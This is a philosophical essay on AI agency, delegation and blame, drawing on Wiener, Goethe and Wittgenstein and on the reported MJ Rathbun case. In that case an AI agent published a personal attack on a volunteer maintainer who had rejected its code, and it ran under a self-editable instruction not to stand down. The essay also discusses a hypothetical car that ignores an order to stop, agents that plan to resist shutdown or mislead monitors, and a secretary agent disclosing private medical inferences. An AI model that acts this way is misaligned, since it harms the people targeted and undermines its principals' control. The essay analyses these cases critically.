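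In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy alone in his master's house orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. So he does state his purpose. What he leaves out is that the broom should stop once the tub is full, and he notices this in time and shouts at it to stop. But he has forgotten the magic word. He splits the broom with an axe, both halves go on carrying water, and only the returning master can send them back to their corner. The boy blames himself for calling up spirits that he cannot get rid of. The master does not scold him, and merely reminds the spirits that they should come only when he calls. (A less forgiving reader might ask why he left a half-trained boy alone with a working spell.)

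Literal-mindedness explains only part of the boy's trouble, since correcting his order makes no difference. Wiener uses the tale mainly to show that a correction can come too late. If the apprentice had needed to look up the spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener thought people would be in the same position with fast machines, able to stop them in principle but learning too late that they should. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles work but do not signal their position to the brain, so he cannot stand. Similarly, an off switch is little help to someone who does not know when to use it.

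W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" leaves even less room for correction. A sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants three wishes, and a friend wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the friend's son works reports that machinery has killed the son and that the company, while admitting no liability, is offering £200. The father's second wish brings something to the door, and he uses the third to send it away. He had not said that the money must not come through his son's death, though he would have said so at once if asked. Jacobs also puts some of the blame on the decision to wish at all, since the sergeant major had thrown the paw on the fire and urged his friend to let it burn.

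Wiener's own examples are more realistic. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he cannot sell all the bottles. A machine that learns strategy from war games wins on points while the country it serves is destroyed. Wiener expected disaster wherever two essentially foreign agencies work together towards one purpose. He advised anyone starting a machine too fast to interrupt to be quite sure they had given it the purpose they really want. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he returned to the story of the monkey's paw and observed that magic gives people what they ask for, which may be neither what they intend nor what they should have asked for.

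### Is the fault always in the arrangement?

Radanliev concludes from his cases that apparent failures of AI are failures of governance, rooted in human choices about design and accountability. He argues that artificial agents fail because people give them goals that are under-specified, conflicting or too loosely constrained.

The Golem fits this well, since the rabbi knew the danger and had the remedy but forgot to use it. The apprentice, whom Radanliev does not discuss, also fits well. Talos fits less well, because Radanliev himself says that the giant fell to Medea's manipulation and not to a malfunction. The nail at his ankle may be poor design, but an enemy had to exploit it.

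All goals are under-specified, so under-specification alone cannot explain why some orders end badly. The housekeeper's order was as incomplete as the father's wish, and she got her soup. The difference lies in who carries out the order and whether anyone can step in. Radanliev's thesis is more convincing as a claim about these arrangements, and his practical proposals fit that reading because none of them depends on perfect wording. He wants AI systems that outsiders can audit and operators can interrupt, with limits on their capabilities, releases that can be reversed, and monitoring of the largest training runs.

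Even then, a failure of arrangement may be nobody's fault. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) attributes to Wiener the view that technology can go wrong even in the hands of the most responsible engineers, because it interacts with its surroundings in ways that nobody can fully predict or control. But in an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger of machines getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness". The two views are compatible, since some disasters happen because people didn't bother to think, while others happen even though people thought as hard as anyone could ask. Only those who didn't bother to think deserve blame, though the others may also owe an explanation.

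The legends also do not establish that responsibility always stays with humans. Radanliev defines moral agency as requiring intention, an understanding of norms, and accountability, and he holds that artificial systems lack it. His conclusion follows from that position and does not depend on the Golem. He also leaves out Frankenstein's creature because, he says, it raises other themes, chiefly the responsibility of creators. The creature would have tested his thesis harder than the Golem does, because it has grievances and reasons of its own.

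### Agents that guess

A sceptic will say that stories prove nothing about real systems, since Goethe included the flood because his poem needed it. Radanliev answers that he is comparing structures and does not claim that myths predict machine learning. That is a fair reply, but a shared structure shows only that a kind of failure is possible, not how common it is. The tales are more useful for finding out what people mean by an order, which is how Wittgenstein used his dice example.

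The sceptic also has a better argument, which is that literal-mindedness is out of date. Ask a current language model for a game to play with children and it will hardly propose dice for money. What it has picked up from human writing is not far from the custom which, for Wittgenstein, gives orders their content. An agent sent for soupmeat would probably get most of Lieber's eight points right, and could find the usual butcher in old receipts. The broom is a poor model of such a system. (The skill does not guarantee good conduct. The model behind the agent in the Medicare case could presumably have explained why researchers should not force their way into government systems.)

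But an agent that fills gaps can fill them wrongly, and somebody then has to answer for the guess. Wiener saw part of this difficulty in slavery, where masters wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Unlike the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which has no view about what the boy wants, an agent that works out what its principal probably meant is exercising discretion. The better it gets at this, the less what it does depends on her words.

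A person who guesses what an instruction means shares the responsibility for guessing. Wittgenstein imagines someone objecting that a teacher only gets the pupil to guess his intention. Wittgenstein replies that if the pupil really is choosing between several interpretations, "he could ask; and I could and should answer him." A servant who could have asked but did not has done something wrong. An AI agent cannot bear that share of responsibility, so it falls to the people around the agent. The principal can fairly be held responsible for failing to give information that only she had. Those who built or deployed the agent are responsible for guesses that no competent person would have made, and for its habit of guessing when it could have asked.

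### "Clear my week"

On Friday evening the research leader writes to her secretary agent, "Clear my week." She wants time for a grant application. Her calendar for the coming week has a group meeting, two calls with collaborators, an interview with a journalist, a hospital appointment, and a doctoral examination for which an examiner from abroad has already bought a plane ticket.

An agent as literal as the broom cancels all six. She protests that she did not mean the examination, and she is right, although she wasn't thinking of it as she typed. If asked, she would have excluded it at once, as anyone who knows universities would have expected. But if asked about the interview with the journalist, she would have had to think it over. She had no intention about the interview for the agent to discover, so whatever the agent did, it would have been deciding for her.

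Now suppose the agent is better at guessing. It keeps the examination and the hospital appointment and postpones everything else. It also infers from the hospital entry and the request for a free week that she is having treatment, and tells her collaborators that she will be away for medical reasons. No literal reading of "clear my week" leads to that message. One collaborator, worried about their joint project, begins looking for another partner.

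Whether or not the message exceeded the authority she had given the agent, she has to put this right with her collaborators, because only she can tell them what she meant. Whether she deserves blame depends on details such as whether she knew that the agent wrote its own explanations and could read her medical appointments. The company that supplied the agent should also explain why it didn't ask her what reason to give, since answering would have taken her five seconds.

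She could reduce the risk by writing down in advance how she wants to use her time and what should stay confidential, though Lieber would expect those instructions to need interpreting too. The agent could also ask more questions, but if it had asked about all six entries, she might as well have cleared the week herself. It has to judge which gaps are worth asking about. She probably had little say in how it does that, because it depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

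## Whether an AI agent acts, and whether it can be blamed

It is natural to say that the secretary agent told the collaborators about the research leader's health, but much less natural to say it should be ashamed of itself. One question is whether an AI agent acts or whether things only happen in it, as they do in a thermostat. A separate question is whether it is a moral agent, a being that can grasp and respond to moral reasons and so can be morally responsible. A dog that steals a sausage and a baby who throws his spoon on the floor both act, but neither is a moral agent. Someone can therefore believe that AI agents act and still think it senseless to blame them.

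### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines, and it used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers work on code together. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. As Willison (2026) recounts, the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

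The refusal was routine. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was not worth having. Shambaugh worried about how the agent's post would affect his reputation. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he says a person who came across it would be confused but would, he hoped, ask him about it. He was less sure what another AI agent would make of it.

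GitHub's records show that the agent MJ Rathbun was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack, about 1,100 words long, eight hours in. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the whole thing a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. The agent then kept running for six more days.

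Nobody can check most of this. The operator's statement even includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", presumably by mistake. Shambaugh notes that the agent worked too fast for a person, made obvious factual errors, later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. But there are no logs beyond its activity on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it messages at any point. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) uses the word "allegedly" in describing the case.

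### Acting for a reason

On the standard philosophical account, an action differs from a mere movement because someone does it for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense. In her example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is working the pump, which he does to fill the tank and kill the people in the house. He also casts a moving shadow on some rocks. If he has not noticed the shadow, the question of why he is casting it does not apply.

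In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson added that a person's reason must cause the action. The reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it. In *Agency* (1971), he argued that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under at least one description. Someone who empties a cup of coffee down the sink, believing it is tea, does not intend to pour away coffee, but it is still her action because she meant to empty the cup.

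Anscombe's question "Why?" seems to apply to MJ Rathbun. We can say that it looked up Shambaugh's history to write about him, and that it wrote about him to protest against the refusal or to get its code accepted. These steps fit together like the steps of a plan. But a language model can supply an answer to almost any "Why?", and the answer may have little to do with what produced the behaviour. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), make this point about explanations that models give after the event. It is not decisive, because people also sincerely invent reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers tended to choose the right-hand item in a row of identical stockings but explained their choice by its quality. Davidson's account poses a harder problem, because it requires that a desire and a belief caused the post, and philosophers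 disagree about whether anything inside a language model counts as a desire or a belief.

Other accounts require less. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), call a system an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which someone observes it. A machine that learns noughts and crosses appears to its opponent to adapt its play, but someone who can read the whole program sees it following one fixed rule. MJ Rathbun, as Shambaugh encountered it, easily meets the conditions, but so does a spam filter that learns.

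The philosopher Jon Bowen proposes a better test in an essay in *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019). He thinks the mark of pursuing a goal is changing one's behaviour flexibly to get around an obstacle, and that people and animals can simply see this. A dropped object stops when it reaches the ground, but a person who wants to go deeper fetches a shovel, and then perhaps a drill. MJ Rathbun had a goal by this test, since it tried another route after Shambaugh closed the first one.

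The seven capacities in Chai and Railton's account of agency also come in degrees, so an agent can be very limited. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path without doing any of this. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, as long as one remembers how little it can do.

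Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI systems with corporations, which are more complicated than a single person. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A company can have all of these without having a brain. It can even adopt a view that most of its directors reject. Suppose the directors vote separately on whether a plant is unsafe and on whether the company can afford to repair it. A majority may vote yes on each question, which together commits the company to repairs, even though only a minority of directors voted yes on both. If companies can act, then not being human does not by itself prevent AI agents from acting.

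So MJ Rathbun acted, in the sense used by List and by Chai and Railton. Whether it acted for a reason, as Anscombe's poisoner did, depends on whether machines can have beliefs and desires, which is still disputed.

### Whose goals an agent pursues

*Asymmetric Communication* treats so-called agentic AI as human agency delegated through computers. This suggests a possible objection that an agent's smaller goals have no meaning apart from the goals that humans set. Suppose a passenger tells a driverless taxi to take her to the station, and the car forms the sub-goal of getting into the left lane. Being in the left lane has no point except as a step towards the station, which she chose, so any purpose in the lane change is hers. The same is true of every other step, so on this view the car never pursues anything of its own. The philosopher Deborah Johnson took a related view in *Computer Systems*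 (2006), arguing that a computer's directedness towards goals always remains tied to that of its designers and users.

This works well for the lane change, but less well when a step defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. Chai and Railton describe agents that might plan to prevent people from switching them off, mislead whoever monitors them, or quietly divert resources to themselves. Suppose the passenger changes her mind and tells the car to stop, but it locks the doors and drives on because stopping would keep it from reaching the station. Her goal is now to get out, so only the instruction the car still holds can explain the locked doors. The goal that explains the car's behaviour is therefore in the car, regardless of who put it there.

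MJ Rathbun is a less dramatic but real case. Its operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The attack antagonized a person whose approval such a contribution needed, and it helped to end the experiment. A defender of the argument could reply that serving someone badly is still serving them, as when a plumber floods the kitchen while trying to mend the sink. But the plumber's mistaken belief about the pipes explains the flood, and explaining the attack in the same way means crediting the agent with beliefs of its own.

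A human may not have written all of the agent's goals. An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text called a soul document, which it can edit. MJ Rathbun's contained the instruction "Don't stand down", and the operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent changed or added others. The standard version of the document includes an invitation for the agent to make such changes. Chai and Railton observe that the idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside the agent.

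The argument is right, though, that an agent has nothing at stake. It is hard to name anything MJ Rathbun would have gained if matplotlib had accepted the code, whereas a human newcomer would have had a line for her CV and the pleasure of seeing her work in use. Having nothing at stake doesn't prevent an agent from acting, but it matters a good deal for blame.

### Agency as something people attribute

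Bruno Latour counted as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it intends to. In a 1988 essay, he discussed an automatic door-closer that had broken down, prompting someone to put up a notice saying it was on strike. People often leave doors open and let in draughts, so a building's owner can hire a porter to shut them or install a spring. The spring does the porter's job, but a small child or a frail visitor may not be strong enough to push against it. Latour thought that a sociologist who described only the humans would fail to explain why the door stays shut.

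By that standard MJ Rathbun acted, but so did the label that marked the task as suitable for beginners. Latour's notion helps investigators trace how a harm came about, because it keeps them from overlooking the equipment. It doesn't help them decide who should answer for it. Timaite and Castelle go further and warn that crediting things with agency can draw attention away from the people who have power over those things.

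Timaite and Castelle keep Latour's idea that agency does not sit inside an individual, but they tie it to accountability. On their account, whether people treat something as an agent depends on the social setting, the observer and the circumstances. They borrow a distinction between flexibility and accountability from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers the capacity to control one's behaviour, shape it towards a result, and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, and having a right and a duty to act. They apply this scheme to six definitions of software agents from the 1990s. All six include control, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any element of accountability.

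They suggest some everyday tests for present-day agents. Would a user blame the agent for a failure, or think that it could truly answer for what it did? Would she give it a present and expect one in return? They find little agency in the systems people call agents as long as such questions sound absurd. They expect the word "agent" to make sense only when people or courts consistently hold these systems to account. California has come close to this with driverless cars, granting them permission to operate within set limits and also withdrawing it.

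This account explains why readers saw MJ Rathbun so differently, which the other accounts leave out. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Those readers treated it as a wronged contributor, while others saw a malfunctioning program.

But attributions can be mistaken. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy tried a sow for killing a child and had her hanged. The court seriously held her accountable, but that did not make her a moral agent. Slave-owning societies made the opposite mistake on a vast scale, denying standing to people who were moral agents. Timaite and Castelle themselves seem to allow for error when they compare researchers who look for deception in language models with diviners among the Azande of central Africa, who could not be wrong if agency were nothing more than attribution.

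### What blame requires

Philosophers who deny that AI agents can deserve blame disagree about what the agents lack. Many say they lack a grasp of moral reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), hold that a responsible person acts from a process that recognises reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern and sometimes reacts to them. A language model can list the moral objections to a smear as well as most people can, but Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that a being that cannot feel anything does not know what it is to hurt someone, so it cannot grasp why hurting people is wrong.

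MJ Rathbun's conduct provides some evidence on both sides. Its soul document contained one rule, a coarsely worded ban on behaving obnoxiously or leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". It still published the attack. After people criticised it, it posted an apology, which looks like a response to a moral reason, but it left the attack online. A person who apologised for a libel but left it online would be insincere or would have missed the point of apologising.

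In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson began from what people do when they blame. He contrasted resentment and gratitude, which belong to dealings between people who expect goodwill from each other, with the "objective" attitude of regarding someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Gary Watson later developed the idea that blame addresses a demand to someone who can understand it. MJ Rathbun was unusually easy to address in one way, because it answered comments at all hours, but it is unclear who was answering. The agent started each session afresh from its files, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so the model that wrote the apology may not have been the one that wrote the attack. Chai and Railton recognise the problem in general terms, noting that developers continually update and replace these systems and that one process may involve several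 agents.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be held responsible, because a responsible being must be a possible object of punishment and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Chai and Railton disagree, but they still place responsibility for an agent's conduct with its producer or user, at least in the near term. Sometimes neither seems at fault, as when an autonomous car that has passed every safety test causes an accident although the person on board took due care. They suggest that authorities could then penalise the agent by limiting its resources or its freedom of action. Since the agent has goals, such limits would set it back, and it could learn from them.

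Timaite and Castelle object that current models do not keep learning once they are in use. This objection is weaker when an agent has files that carry lessons from one session to the next. The operator's remark about acting more professionally might have taught the agent this way, but that would still have been training, in Strawson's objective sense. A dog owner who withholds a treat need not think the dog deserves to go without. Chai and Railton make a reasonable case for correcting AI agents, but a penalty can correct behaviour without being deserved.

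Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent moral if its actions can cause good or evil, and accountable if it is the source of that good or evil, but they do not call it responsible. As remedies, they propose modifying the agent, isolating it or deleting it. MJ Rathbun would qualify for all three. None of these remedies involves blaming the agent, so a critic may wonder why they call it "moral" if people are only meant to repair or remove it.

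List is more hopeful. He thinks an artificial system could in principle be a responsible agent if it could form judgements about right and wrong and control its actions accordingly. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they meet this standard or somebody else has taken on the liability. His comparison with companies is weaker for responsibility than it was for action. Chai and Railton point out that authorities can fine a company, or break it up, without supposing that it has a unified mind or moral feelings. That is true, but a company has directors who can understand a complaint and be ashamed of what the company did, and shareholders whom a fine costs money, while an AI agent has no such people inside it.

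When the news site Ars Technica reported on the attack, it included quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken, because a reporter had used AI to produce them. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thinks trust worked as it should here, since readers knew whom to be unhappy with and how to put pressure on the site. The reporter also had a reputation to lose, whereas MJ Rathbun's apology had no consequences for the agent, and at that point nobody knew who its operator was.

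### A person that a court could arrest

We may not need to settle what an AI agent understands before deciding how to treat it. The information scientist Osonde Osoba, writing in the collection by Newman and colleagues, describes agency as close to a useful fiction that lets people assign responsibility cleanly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer to solve practical problems. Communities can confer some of these without the others, as they do with property, where someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. An AI agent could be subject to sanctions and able to make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

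Their examples involve different parts of the bundle. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori, who have duties of guardianship towards it. Maritime law, by contrast, makes a thing liable for harm. A court can arrest a ship and, if the owners do not appear, sell it to pay the claim. The procedure exists because owners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, not because anyone believes the ship is guilty. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. A court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

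Leibo and colleagues would extend this to "culpability" without consciousness, which claims too much. A community can decide who pays, but it cannot decide who deserves blame, any more than the court at Falaise could. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction, because they hold that communities confer moral as well as legal personhood. But the ship and the river do not support them here, since people have duties to the river and can recover money from the ship without blaming either.

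Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owners because it is valuable and they can't copy it. But Shambaugh observes that an agent such as MJ Rathbun is easy to edit and can be copied endlessly. If GitHub had closed its account in February, the operator could have set up another agent from the same files that evening. Seizing money would put more pressure on the operator, but nothing suggests that MJ Rathbun had any.

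The most serious objection is that personhood for AI agents would launder responsibility. A money launderer passes cash through a business until nobody can tell where it came from. A company could pass its decisions through an AI agent until nobody can tell who made them, and then let the agent answer for the result. In 2019 Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a similar practice as "agency laundering", which does not even require legal personhood. It is enough that someone brings a technology into a decision and lets it keep others from demanding an account. Timaite and Castelle fear that legal personhood would give companies a way to avoid liability for their products. (One airline has already tried to defend itself by calling its chatbot a separate legal entity.)

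A comment posted from MJ Rathbun's own account disputed that the operator was responsible, because a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a line to the agent's instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it. The argument fails in any case, because someone who cannot correct an agent afterwards has more reason to be careful beforehand, and this operator could have switched the agent off at any time.

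Leibo and colleagues can answer the charge of laundering by pointing out that they recommend this kind of personhood chiefly for agents whose owner no longer exists or cannot be found. But for about a week nobody could find the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun, only because the owner kept quiet. If an agent is held liable in its owner's place whenever the owner can't be found, owners have a reason to hide. Maritime law suggests a remedy, because arresting a ship does not in itself release the owner, whom the injured party can often sue as well. Making an agent liable would launder very little responsibility if a human remained liable too.

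Shambaugh asks for rules to identify AI agents, make their ownership traceable and hold operators liable, and to require platforms to enforce them. His proposal overlaps with what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable name under which others can find an agent and impose consequences on it. A register of such names would have helped Shambaugh if MJ Rathbun's entry had led to its operator. It would help less against an agent that really had outlived its owner, and the comparison with the arrested ship is most persuasive in that case.

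## Human agency: when the result is still one's own doing

MJ Rathbun's operator could be liable for the attack on Shambaugh without having attacked anyone, but people care about more than who has to pay. They are proud or ashamed of their own acts, and they thank or resent others for theirs. So it matters whether an AI agent's acts are also its principal's own doing.

### Acting through a proxy

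People do many things through others. When a homeowner gives someone power of attorney and the proxy signs the papers, the owner still sells the house. Ludwig (2017) argues in *Proxy Agency* that authorising the proxy is itself part of the sale, and that the proxy only takes the last step. The other side also has to accept the arrangement. For example, a spokesperson's words commit her company only because the company and its audience both treat what she announces in that role as the company's announcement.

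A principal can act through an agent without knowing the details of what the agent does. If someone gives an agent power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying whatever shares she buys. Ludwig holds that he is intentionally handling his investments through her, but is not intentionally buying those particular shares. In the same way, when the research leader's secretary agent turns down a journalist, the research leader is intentionally handling her correspondence but not intentionally turning down that journalist.

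Some things also can't be done by proxy. In Ludwig's example, you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. Similarly, citizens don't vote on a bill when the legislators they elected vote on it, although the citizens have a part in making the law.

An AI agent does not fit easily into philosophical accounts of proxies. Ludwig holds that a proxy accepts the role and exercises her own agency in it. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, adds that authorisation is an agreement by which the principal gives the proxy a power to act, and that both parties must be capable of intentions. A dog cannot be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. The owner may have to pay for the damage it does, but Garcia-Godinez calls this owning the consequences of an act, which differs from being its author. He draws the same distinction for human proxies.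 Suppose a company asks its spokesperson to announce a policy in her own words, and she uses derogatory language. The company has announced the policy but may not be the author of the insults, though it can still be responsible for them as their owner.

If an AI agent is like the dog, the research leader is responsible for the consequences of all its letters but is the author of none, not even one confirming a meeting that she asked for. That seems too strict. Ludwig's account suggests an alternative, because communities can give a function to a thing as well as to a person. A royal seal cannot agree to anything, yet people accept a sealed document as the king's decree, and they could accept the agent's messages as the research leader's. But a seal has no discretion, and everyone at court knows what it is for. Someone who receives a letter in the research leader's name, with no sign that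 an agent wrote it, will assume that she chose the words.

### Partners, tools and police dogs

Another proposal is that the person and the machine act together. Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, develops it for self-driving cars and military robots. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows rules, and is supervised by someone who can stop or change it, but it cannot understand criticism or defend what it did. Nyholm compares it to a small child. A child who plays with his toys while his parents watch is acting on his own, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked him to, and whose parent checks how he does it, is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the raking.

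Whoever does most of the work is not necessarily responsible for it. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the child holds the gun while the adult supervises. The adult is responsible, and by analogy, so are the people who set a machine's goals and supervise it.

Several people may fit that description. The traveller in a self-driving car chooses the destination, while the company that updates the software determines how the car gets there. To find out who is most responsible, Nyholm proposes asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it conforms to, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. The research leader can switch off the secretary agent, and it is supposed to suit her preferences, but its supplier understands it better. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap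 and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to Nyholm that worries about responsibility remain justified where several people are involved without obviously collaborating.

A more basic objection is that people do not collaborate with the machine at all. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration assumes parties who are of similar status, or who at least behave as if they were. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, takes up this objection in arguing that people should regard AI as a tool under human control. But similar status does not seem necessary for collaboration, since a parent and a small child can rake leaves together.

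Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, identifies the missing element as a shared intention, which two people going for a walk together have and two strangers walking side by side lack. On Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler thinks is the most favourable to Nyholm, each of the two people must intend that *they* go for a walk, their plans must fit together, and both must know all this. A passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car's goal is to reach the address. Neither needs any intention about what the two of them do together, whereas the child in the garden can easily have one.

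Köhler concludes that the passenger is using an instrument that is also an agent in a minimal sense, like a police dog. Under the standards we already have for police dogs, the trainer must prepare the dog for the job and warn its users of the risks, and the handler must take care that it does not harm bystanders. Köhler expects stricter standards for AI, because designers and users have more control over it than anyone has over a dog.

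He seems right about cars. A programming agent that drafts a plan, takes the user's corrections and hands parts of the job back comes closer to Bratman's conditions, and people will go on calling it a colleague. But nobody takes the share of the blame that a human colleague would. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people attribute less responsibility to machine agents than to other people. It warns that a person paired with a machine agent may end up bearing too much responsibility.

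### Control when nobody is watching

People normally control the instruments they use, but an AI agent can run for hours without anyone watching it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can still control a system that runs this way. His main example is weapons that select and attack targets after launch with no human able to intervene, but he begins with the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it switches the heating on and off all day without him, but the temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a cleverer thermostat that senses how warm he feels. He wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood thinks he controlled the thermostat throughout and simply forgot about his colleague.

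People exercise this control through decisions they make beforehand. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Whoever deploys it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night, and program it to shut down after an hour. Each restriction rules out some of the things that could go wrong. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. They must also be competent, meaning they know the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do.

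A system that someone uses in this way extends the user's will. Wood contrasts it with systems onto which people offload their will, and his main example is software that only gives advice. An officer receives a list of recommended targets, trusts the software's judgment above his own, and approves them. He presses the button for every strike but has decided nothing. So a person who gives the final approval may have willed the result less than someone who set the limits and went home. How people use the software matters more than its type, and Wood accepts that the same kind of advice can also make an officer a better judge. (Mühlhoff's teacher who enters unread grades is in the officer's position.)

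Two assumptions restrict where this argument applies. Wood assumes that the system does not keep learning while in use. This excludes an agent such as MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own soul document. He also assumes that the system operates within narrow limits. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, but the instruction "handle my correspondence" sets no such limit. The research leader could set one, for instance by letting the agent write only to colleagues and only about dates.

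A person can also have control in Wood's sense while being grossly careless. Wood insists that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his weapon, but does so criminally badly. That is a good reason to hold the man responsible, but it doesn't mean he decided where the bullet would land.

### Two letters of condolence

Suppose the research leader's former supervisor dies. She tells her agent what she wants his widow to know: that he once sat up all night checking her figures, that she is sorry to have missed his last lecture, and that she will come to the funeral. The agent writes and sends the letter in Portuguese, the only language the widow reads. The research leader does not read Portuguese, so she could not have checked it.

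In the same month, a collaborator writes about a delayed dataset and mentions in the last line that his mother has died. The agent, which has a standing instruction to answer promptly and kindly, sends him a letter of condolence within a minute. The letter is better written than the one to the widow, and the research leader never sees it or the collaborator's message.

The first letter is hers. She decided what to tell the widow, and the agent extended her will into a language she doesn't know. The second is harder to classify with Wood's distinction. She offloaded the decision to write, but she also set the policy, knew that people sometimes write about deaths, and ruled out unkind replies. By the thermostat standard, the letter was under her control, and she would have had to answer for it if it had been cruel. But she has not offered her collaborator condolences. People write such letters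 to let the bereaved know that they have thought about the loss. She has not thought about his, and she won't know about the letter when he thanks her for it a week later.

Presidents send condolences that their staff have written, and nobody feels cheated, because the families know how such letters are produced and take them as an act of the office. This meets Ludwig's condition that the audience accept the arrangement. The collaborator's case is different because the collaborator had not accepted any such arrangement.

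It would not obviously help if the research leader read the second letter and clicked "send". In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a deadly shooting at another university and disclosed at the end that ChatGPT had supplied the wording. People had presumably approved the message, and its sentiments were unobjectionable, but students were offended and the college apologised. Someone can approve a sentiment without feeling it, and the students could not tell whether anyone at the college had felt this one.

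In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) offers the useful rule that AI should serve as a "care prosthesis", improving a person's ability to notice and respond without taking over the relationship. The rule draws on the ethics of care, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another and treats noticing another person's need as the first step in caring for them. By this rule, the agent should have told the research leader that her collaborator's mother had died. A busy person can easily miss a last line about a death, and an agent that catches it helps both her and her collaborator. She could then write the reply herself, even if it was only three clumsy sentences.

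### Who deserves the praise

Suppose the agent also writes a grant application from the research leader's notes, she sends it unread, and the application wins. She would deserve blame if it had contained an invented result, because carelessness can be enough for blame. But she doesn't necessarily deserve praise for its elegance, since credit usually takes effort and skill. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe this imbalance in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023).

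In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss the positive counterpart of the responsibility gap. An achievement gap opens when a job produces something good but nobody has contributed enough for it to count as an achievement. They worry more about the effect on work than about unclaimed credit, since people find meaning in their jobs partly through what they achieve. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) helps to show why delegation threatens such achievement. On her account, an achievement is the product of a difficult process that the person competently brought about. Delegating to a machine can remove the difficulty, the competence or both.

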